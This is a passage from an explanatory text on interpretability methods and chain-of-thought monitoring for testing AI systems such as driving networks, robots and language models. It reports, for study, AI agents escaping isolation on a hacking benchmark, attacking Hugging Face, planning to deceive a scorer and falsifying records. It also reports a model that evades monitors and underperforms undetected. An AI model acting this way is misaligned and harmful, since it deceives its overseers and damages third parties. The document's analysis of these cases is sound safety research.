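If h₂ is 1 whenever a pedestrian is in view and 0 otherwise, a probe on this layer will detect pedestrians without error, even though h₂ has no effect on the steering. Real networks can carry unused information because the image contains it and nothing in training removed it.

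To test use, researchers change the activations and watch the output. One way is steering, which needs a concept vector, a direction in the space of activations that stands for a concept. A common recipe is to average the activations over examples with the concept and subtract the average over examples without it. A probe's weight vector w_k can also serve. The tester adds the vector v to the activations h with some strength α:

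h′ = h + αv

If v represents "pedestrian" and the network uses that information, adding v to h should make the simulated car brake on an empty road. The tester can also remove the concept by subtracting the part of h that points along v, which is called ablation.

In activation patching, which needs no concept vector, the tester runs the network on two inputs, such as the same street with and without a pedestrian, and copies one layer's activations from the first run into the second. If the brake command is 0.8 with the pedestrian and 0.1 without, and patching raises the 0.1 to 0.66, the patch has transferred (0.66 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 80 per cent of the pedestrian's effect on the brake command. Repeating this for each layer shows which layers carry the relevant information.

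Negative results from ablation are hard to interpret. A network may store the same information along several directions, and the others still work after the tester removes one. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". If a new probe trained after the ablation can still read the concept, unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence that the network does not use it. Positive results can also mislead, because a strong enough push in almost any direction will change what a network does. Researchers therefore compare the effect of each concept vector with that of random vectors of the same length.

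### A network that plans its moves

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) took all of these steps with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and good players have to think ahead.

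The agent learned from rewards alone, over 250 million moves. It was not given a model of the game or programmed to plan. Its network has three layers. Each layer holds 32 activations for every square of the 8 × 8 board and updates them three times before each move.

Bush and colleagues first had to guess what a plan might look like inside the network. They settled on two concepts for each square:

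- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never",
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

They labelled the data automatically by letting the agent play 3,000 games and then checking what it had done on each square. They trained a linear probe for each concept and layer, and tested the probes on another 1,000 games. Each probe took as input only the 32 activations for one square and assigned the square to one of five classes, so it needed just 160 weights. For comparison, they trained baseline probes on the raw board.

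Most squares are "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the fraction of a probe's answers for a class that are right with the fraction of the class's true cases that it finds. They averaged the score over the five classes so that each direction counted as much as "never". In the second layer, this average was 0.86 for the agent's steps and 0.93 for box pushes. The baselines reached 0.23 and 0.25, or 0.46 and 0.52 when they were also given the eight neighbouring squares.

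In a puzzle where everything is visible, the board already determines much of what a good player will do, so the input implicitly contains that information. The comparison with the baselines shows that the network had computed it and stored it where a very simple readout could recover it.

Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict which action the agent would take one, two and up to ten moves later. These probes took a whole layer as input and had 64 times as many weights, but they did little better than their baseline. The agent seems to store its plan as a map of the board rather than as a list of moves.

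The probes' readings, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of a level, the readings became steadily more accurate over the fifteen extra updates. In specially built levels, the agent had to notice that an obvious first push would block a corridor. It solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without extra moves, but needed three extra moves to solve at least half of those with the longest, as one would expect of a search that spreads from square to square.

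None of this proves that the agent acts on the arrows, so Bush and colleagues tested it on levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They ran it on 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection, and repeated the experiment with five trained probes and five random ones.

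| Layer | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors worked much better than the random ones in every case. But some random vectors must also have diverted the agent quite often, because their results for the agent's route had a standard deviation of more than 30 points across the five probes. Perhaps any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent. A success rate of 56 per cent is therefore less impressive than it would seem without the random comparison.

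Weak interventions had no effect, and very strong ones failed, probably because they pushed the activations outside the range that occurred in training. Interventions could also improve the agent's play. When it had to move immediately, the agent solved none of 200 levels with a corridor trap, but it solved some of them after Bush and colleagues added the correct arrows. This improvement makes it harder to dismiss the effects of steering as mere damage to the network.

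*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights of a similar Sokoban network to partly explain how it builds its plans. Certain channels each represent future pushes in one direction. The weights between these channels extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative values at obstacles erase dead ends. This agrees well with the probe results, although one researcher worked on both studies.

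### What this would mean for a driving or flight network

Probes might supply some of the log entries that an end-to-end network lacks, such as the predicted paths that investigators read after the Tempe crash.

Following the Sokoban design, testers could divide the road ahead into cells and train a probe to read whether the car will enter each cell within the next three seconds. Labeling would take almost no work, since the recorder already stores where the car went. Testers would then add the "never" vector to the lane ahead in a simulator and check whether the car changes lanes more often than it does with random vectors. Probes for the movements of other road users would take more work, because they need ground truth about those movements. For an aircraft, the cells could be blocks of airspace.

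Looking for plans in a driving network such as PilotNet would be harder than in the Sokoban network. The Sokoban network stores information about each square in a corresponding position, so Bush and colleagues knew where to look. PilotNet's convolutional layers preserve the layout of the image, but the three layers that produce its steering command need not. The version that Bojarski and colleagues examined also worked from single images, so it couldn't have carried a plan from one moment to the next. Bush and colleagues studied only games, and they say it remains open whether agents in general learn to plan.

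A run-time monitor would need more accurate readings. In about 8 per cent of cases where the second-layer probe predicted that the agent would push a box in a particular direction, the agent didn't. Some of these may be plans that the agent later changed, which a tester would want to know about, but the probe can't distinguish them from reading errors. Even a 1 per cent error rate would produce a wrong reading every ten seconds on average if the monitor took ten readings a second.

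### Features that nobody specified

A probe finds only what the tester thought of looking for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) promise a list of the network's concepts without that guess. An SAE is a small network that rewrites the activations h as a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from the list:

f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

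‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is small when ĥ is close to h. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is small when few features are active. A larger λ gives shorter explanations that reconstruct h less accurately. Some versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

The features come without names, so a person or another language model labels each one by looking at the inputs that activate it. A label such as "red objects" is a guess until someone tests it.

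A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have low reconstruction loss without having learned the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features to count how many an SAE recovered. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. Real networks may differ from this artificial data, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

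Researchers have therefore asked whether SAEs help with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on using them to try to detect harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2. They had expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar data, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's safeguards. To test them on unfamiliar data, they used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

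An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than those trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some useful information.

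The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing similar failures by other groups as well as its own. It still saw some use for SAEs, which had revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts came from datasets with different formatting, such as brackets at the end. The team removed these differences before training the probes. The source tags on the horse pictures were the same kind of accidental pattern. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such patterns about as well.

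A linear probe is the better first choice for a tester who has a specific question and labelled data. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may still be worth trying when a network misbehaves and nobody has a hypothesis about why.

### Tracing steps inside language models

An SAE identifies features at one point in a network but doesn't show how they lead to the output. Attribution graphs are meant to show this connection. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) build these graphs by first replacing parts of a language model with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to imitate what a part of the network does instead of reconstructing its activations. They can then use features to trace each step for a given prompt.

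The nodes of the graph are the input words, the active features and the possible outputs, and an edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. The graph also has error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Because the graph describes the replacement model, a researcher has to check it by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

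Anthropic released software for making the graphs in May 2025. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. The first version of the method also took as given which earlier words the model attended to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain these attention patterns. Researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a platform that hosts the graphs.

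A newer method from Anthropic reads the activations as words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change in a layer's activations h would alter the final layer, and average this over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer. The model's own output step, the matrix W, then turns the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary:

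scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the activations would tend to make the model produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens.

Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a Claude model answers "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 such prompts, a swap produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of cases for the smallest of three Claude models and 70 per cent for the other two.

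The method also shows that a model can hold information it doesn't use for the task at hand. When Claude read passages in Spanish and other languages, the name of the language appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Claude's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language. But when the task was to continue the text, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. A tester who saw "Spanish" in the lens and assumed the model was using it to write the next sentence would have been wrong.

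The lens can also miss information that a network has, so an empty reading doesn't show that the information is absent. In another experiment, Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width and broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters came before. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task. When Claude was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer.

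The lens captures a small but influential part of the activations. When Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept in two, the part that the lens could express held only 6 to 7 per cent of its variance. In a test where the model had to name something it had thought of, swapping that part brought the new word into the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5 per cent. A tool that accounts for most of the variance may therefore still miss the part that matters for behaviour.

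These results come from a developer studying its own models. The lens mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it works unevenly. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength. Number words did poorly, which is discouraging for vehicles, whose important quantities are distances and speeds.

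### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are closer to the machines that testers have to assess. They take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of two VLAs, one in simulation and one on a real robot arm, by altering their internal activity without retraining them.

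Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five VLAs in more than 420,000 runs, nearly all simulated. In every model, a linear probe could distinguish types of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials, even though information about the instruction was present in its internal representations.

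The model did use instructions to some extent. Without any instruction, its success rate fell from 91.0 to 31.6 per cent on tasks where the scene made the goal fairly obvious, and from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent where it didn't. The models seem to use instructions mainly to work out what the image leaves unclear. This explanation is still tentative, because *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) states that no earlier study had systematically traced how changes in wording affect the computation inside such models.

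Grant and colleagues then applied activation patching to whole episodes. They recorded the activity of π0.5 during one task and copied it, moment by moment, into a run with a different scene and instruction. By their measure, the robot followed the recorded task's movements 99.6 per cent of the time. The rates for two other models were 52 and 57 per cent. On a real arm, π0.5 carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. With random vectors of the same size, it did so in 1 of 48 trials. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

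They conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why VLAs fail when someone moves an object slightly. The experiment shows where the movement commands are, which is useful for placing a recorder, but it doesn't settle what the robot takes into account when it forms them. They copied the activity into layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer module that generates the movements. Activity recorded so close to the output may already contain the finished motor commands for the old position, and a robot that receives those commands would go there however well it normally tracks objects. Without the copied activity, the arm did go to the object's new position.

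SAEs also had problems here. The robot's movements come in blocks of 50 steps, and an SAE trained on the average over a block reproduced more than 95 per cent of the variance in the averaged activity. When Grant and colleagues fed this reconstruction back into π0.5, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent, because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from gripping it. In a separate comparison, an SAE that kept the steps apart preserved a success rate of 81 per cent. Running the machine on the reconstruction is a simple test, and a tester should ask for it before relying on any list of features.

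### Coverage, cost and changing data

These tools explain only part of what a network does. Attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of reader's notes on the method. That is acceptable for a developer debugging one strange answer. For a certifier, however, the remaining three quarters may include the cases that matter, and nobody can identify those cases in advance.

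Labels are a second weak point. Researchers often judge an SAE by having a language model score how well each label fits its feature, then averaging the scores. Smith and colleagues point out that this average can mislead, because a feature that is always active and makes no sense counts no more than one that is rarely active. They tried weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

These methods differ greatly in the computing and human effort they require. Once the labelled data exist, a linear probe on a finished network can take minutes to train, and it adds almost nothing to the computing load in service. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 SAEs to cover five robot models, and found 79 named concepts. Attribution graphs need a transcoder trained for the particular model, and a person has to study each graph.

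The readings also depend on the data used to train the tool. In the Gemma experiment, the linear probes and the SAE probes both did well on familiar prompts, but only the linear probes stayed accurate on unfamiliar ones. A pedestrian probe trained on dry summer streets may fail in snow even if the driving network still detects pedestrians, and testers could not tell from the reading alone whether the probe or the network had failed. They can measure this loss of accuracy by holding back whole conditions from the training data, such as all night drives, instead of a random sample of images.

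Software updates cause the same problem. Bush and colleagues trained new probes for each stage of the agent's training they examined, because the meaning of "where the agent will go next" changes with the agent's behaviour. After each update to a vehicle, testers would have to retrain the probes on the new network and repeat the interventions before relying on the readings again.

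## The machine's own account of its reasons

In 2018 Haugh and colleagues noted that some researchers were designing autonomous systems that report why they act as they do. They thought the approach promising, but warned that testers would still have to instrument the system's internal states. Someone also has to verify the self-reports, which raises the same problems of diagnosis, prediction and trust as the machine's behaviour on a mission.

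Suppose the developers of the vehicle that stops for anything red add a module that writes a sentence explaining each stop, and train it on sentences people wrote about similar scenes. At a stop sign, the module will write "stopping for the stop sign" regardless of which feature the vehicle relied on, because that is what people write about such scenes. The tester now has to verify the module as well as the vehicle, and the module's explanations make the vehicle's fault harder to suspect.

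### Reasons written before and after a decision

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. An explanation that a model writes after its answer therefore can't have influenced that answer. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is text that the model writes before its answer or action, so it could influence them.

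Whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer depends partly on how hard the task is. A model passes its data through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out before it has to write something down. Suppose a drone's planning model predicts the battery level leg by leg, with each leg depending on the result of the last, and can carry out four such steps in one pass through the network. On a route with three legs, it can finish the calculation before it writes anything, so the text that follows may have no effect on the result. On a route with twelve legs, it has to write down the level after the fourth and eighth legs and read those figures back. If a tester changed one of those figures, the final result should change too.

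*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work by Emmons and colleagues for the claim that when a task is difficult enough, the trace becomes a necessary part of the computation. But a necessary trace may still be incomplete. For example, the drone's battery figures would not explain why it considered that route at all. Many driving decisions don't need a trace, since PilotNet steers without writing anything.

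### Adding a hint

Researchers test whether a trace is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the trace mentions it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention the hint.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, and the traces for 60 of those 200 mention the hint as a reason. The disclosure rate is 60/200, or 30 per cent. Answers also vary from run to run, so the tester should ask the questions a second time without the hint. If 20 answers move to the hinted option in that run, about 20 of the 200 switches had nothing to do with the hint, and the rate becomes 60/180, or 33 per cent.

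The approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), they showed that language models can use a chain of thought to rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. Developers have since built reasoning models, which they train to write long traces before answering. Chen and colleagues tested such models with hints and concluded that the models don't always say what they think (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025).

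*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. However, the study used one set of exam questions and only hints that push a model to agree with the user, so its result may not hold for other kinds of hint.

Researchers can also detect unfaithful traces without planting hints. They might ask a model whether the van is closer than the cyclist, and in a separate session whether the cyclist is closer than the van. If it answers yes both times, with a different argument for each, at least one of the arguments can't be the real basis for its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models without hints and finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

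A third approach is to edit the trace. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short or inserted mistakes and found that models could still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the answer evidently didn't depend on every step in the trace.

All these tests share a weakness. They can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, rather than how the model works inside, a point that *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* attributes to Parcalabescu and Frank. A failed hint test is good evidence that a particular trace left out a cause, but a passed one shows only that the model tends to disclose that kind of hint. To learn more, a tester would need probes and interventions on the activations, as Haugh and colleagues had said about self-reports in general.

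### Cars that write before they steer

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a reason of about 40 tokens, and then generates a path for the next six seconds. At a construction site, for example, it wrote that the car was "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers". A full cycle takes 99 milliseconds on NVIDIA's test hardware, including 70 to write the reason.

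NVIDIA taught the model to do this using 700,000 video segments with written reasons. Human annotators first watched the two seconds before a decision and listed whatever might influence it. They then watched the next six seconds, picked the car's decision from a fixed list (such as yielding or changing lane), and wrote a reason using only the items they had listed. Language models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the data in a similar way.

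This procedure keeps annotators from citing events that hadn't happened yet. But they are still watching what a car did and then guessing why. A model that imitates their reasons learns to write, before it acts, what an observer would write afterwards. Those reasons may have little to do with how the model itself chooses a path.

NVIDIA also measured whether the stated reasons agreed with the planned paths. Software converted each path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracted the intended behaviour from the text. Each pair scored 1 if the path and text matched in both speed and steering, and 0 if they didn't or if the software couldn't interpret the text. A separate language model graded the reasons from 0 to 5 by comparing them with the annotators' versions.

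The results below come from a small version of the model, before and after a final stage of training with different rewards.

| Rewarded in the final stage | Grade of the reasons | Agreement with the path | Close encounters with other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final stage | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Good reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

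When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for the quality of its reasons, the reasons got much better grades but matched the car's plans less often. Anyone who judged the model by its explanations would have thought it had improved, and people are easily swayed by fluent explanations. Adding a reward for agreement between reasons and plans raised the agreement score to 0.85, but this is less impressive than it looks, because NVIDIA trained the model directly to increase the quantity being measured.

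Even perfect agreement between the stated action and the car's behavior would not establish that the stated reason caused the action, because the comparison does not test the reason. The vehicle that stops for anything red would score 1 every time it output "stopping for the stop sign" and stopped.

The model's design allows the car's behavior to differ from the written reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the component that generates the path reads the stored internal data for the entire input, including the images, as well as for the written reason. The car can therefore brake for a pedestrian the text never mentions, or fail to brake for one it does mention.

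NVIDIA's results suggest that training a driving model to write reasons improves its path predictions. In challenging scenes, the best of the model's six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the path the car took, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on paths alone. But writing reasons might have helped the model learn better internal representations during training without the reasons guiding its decisions.

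A tester could separate these possibilities by replacing the text and leaving the images alone. If the model has written "yield to the pedestrian", she substitutes "the road is clear", measures how far the path moves, and compares this with the effect of rewording the original sentence without changing its meaning. If both changes have about the same small effect, the path doesn't depend on the meaning of the text. A car that ignores a false statement that the road is clear is safer than one that acts on it, but the tester couldn't use the text as a record of why the car acts.

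### Inferring motives from recorded reasoning

A trace can be useful to an investigator even if it is not fully faithful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called traces a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* summarises the argument that, because today's language models reason in ordinary language, people can check the text for an intent to misbehave.

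Monitorability is the degree to which someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the traces. It differs from faithfulness, because a trace can be accurate in everything it states and still omit the fact that would reveal the misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes measuring two parts of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the trace) and coverage (whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

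An incident in July 2026 showed what investigators can learn from such records. OpenAI was running thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking skills. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to establish why. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had some 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

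Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the prescribed way, a defect that ExploitGym estimates affects 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. They had found another way to produce the required answers, but they repeatedly wrote in their traces that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. Their recorded reasoning suggests that they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how this program worked so that they could deceive it. To an outsider who had not seen the traces, the obvious explanation would be that they were trying to steal the answers to the test.

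OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. Investigators who looked only at the agents' actions and surroundings would have found it very hard to discover a motive based on a rule that didn't exist.

Wijk and colleagues had other AI agents label the motives of 100 participants who joined at the peak of the attack. A participant could have several motives.

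| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts alone hardly show that the scorer mattered more than the solutions, since nearly all the agents had both motives. The better evidence is that many of them had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that they could collect information about the scorer for the others, which makes little sense if they only wanted answers for themselves.

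The traces are also more credible because they are incriminating. Agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task and that they wanted to fake evidence. A model trying to justify its conduct would be unlikely to write this. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but apparently not their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of their traces, so the models may never have learned to take readers into account.

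The absence of a motive from a trace is much weaker evidence than its presence, because an agent may have a motive that doesn't appear in the text. The count of 21 agents labelled as wanting to help others is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate, assuming the labels are right.

The labels may be wrong. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check them carefully, and they relied on AI agents for most of the reading because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These AI readers were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The readers made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the AI readers were deliberately misleading.

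The records also had defects. Agents had falsified actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

The investigators couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it, which was the most serious limitation in studying the agents' motives. With access, they could have restarted agents from a point just before they joined, told half of them that no program would read their transcripts, and counted how many in each half still took part. Without that experiment, the traces support a convincing account of the agents' motives but can't confirm that the supposed scorer caused the attack. The investigation did not cover how training had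 produced the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily.

OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could publish. It limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, though they state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* at the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access the NTSB has when it investigates accidents.

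### How long traces will stay readable

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* names two developments that could make traces useless for monitoring. The first is a change in training rewards. If developers penalise a model for writing about misbehaviour, it may learn to misbehave without mentioning it in its traces. NVIDIA's experiment showed a milder problem, in which rewarding the text for its quality weakened its connection with the car's plans.

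Changes in model design could have the same effect. In latent reasoning, a model keeps its intermediate results as activations instead of writing them down. If the drone's planning model could run its data through the same layers three times before writing a token, it could do all twelve steps of the battery calculation without writing the figures for the fourth and eighth legs in the trace.

Designs that reuse layers in this way are called looped transformers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses one. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. They expected other companies to take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the paper by Korbak and colleagues, urged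 the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its traces and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to, and could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that it hides coded messages in ordinary text.

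OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it pushed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But monitorability also fell in the standard evaluations, according to a passage from the model's system card (OpenAI's technical safety report) quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. The system card describes the decrease as "substantial", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

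A lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't make up for this in testing, because testers rely partly on the traces to find out whether the rate is really lower. They would have to measure monitorability again for each new version before treating a clean trace as evidence of good conduct. OpenAI itself concludes from its results that auditing a model needs to go beyond reading its chain of thought.

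## Whether access to the internals helps testers find faults

Working with heat maps or probes takes time that a test team could use to run more tests. The team therefore needs to know whether people who see explanations or internal states find more faults in the same time than people who see only outputs. A faithful explanation may still not help, because testers may misread it or the outputs may already reveal the fault.

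### What a fair comparison needs

Nobody knows how many faults a real system contains, so researchers have to plant some. They should randomly assign testers to see either the outputs alone or the outputs with explanations, and give both groups the same amount of time. They also need to include fault-free systems and count how many the testers reject, because a tester who rejects every system would otherwise appear to find every fault.

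Suppose that each group examines 20 versions of a pedestrian detector, half of them faulty, with these results:

| | Outputs only | Outputs and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty versions rejected | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Sound versions rejected | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Share of rejections that were correct | 86% | 57% |

The group with heat maps found more faults, but mostly because it rejected more versions overall, both faulty and sound. The difference matters more when faults are rare. If 50 of 1,000 versions were faulty, at these rates the group without heat maps would reject 30 faulty versions and 95 sound ones, while the group with heat maps would reject 40 faulty versions and 570 sound ones.

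None of the studies of people described below meets all these conditions. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a shared collection of misleading datasets and buggy models, and warned that existing evaluations might not carry over to real debugging. Anderson and colleagues' experiment with a strategy game they built comes fairly close, because it had a control group and only people who saw reward bars noticed the agent's bug. But the experiment had only one bug, which nobody had planted, and it included no sound agent.

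### Debugging with charts and heat maps

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched eleven data scientists examine a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input feature, so a person can read each feature's effect from a chart. The researchers had built six common problems into the task.

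| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
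| Arbitrary categories | Grouped working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Few examples to learn from | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Most participants missed the four problems hidden in the data. They hardly needed a tool to spot the outdated data, because the researchers asked about it directly. Every participant had a tool, so the study can't show whether they would have found more or fewer problems from the data and predictions alone.

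From these sessions and a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues conclude that people trusted the tools too much and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to do so.

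In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings for three of the five models, by type of heat map.

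| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected a model whose top-layer weights the researchers had randomized and a model tested on breeds it had never seen. In both cases, as with the wrong labels, they relied mainly on the predictions, which were visibly wrong.

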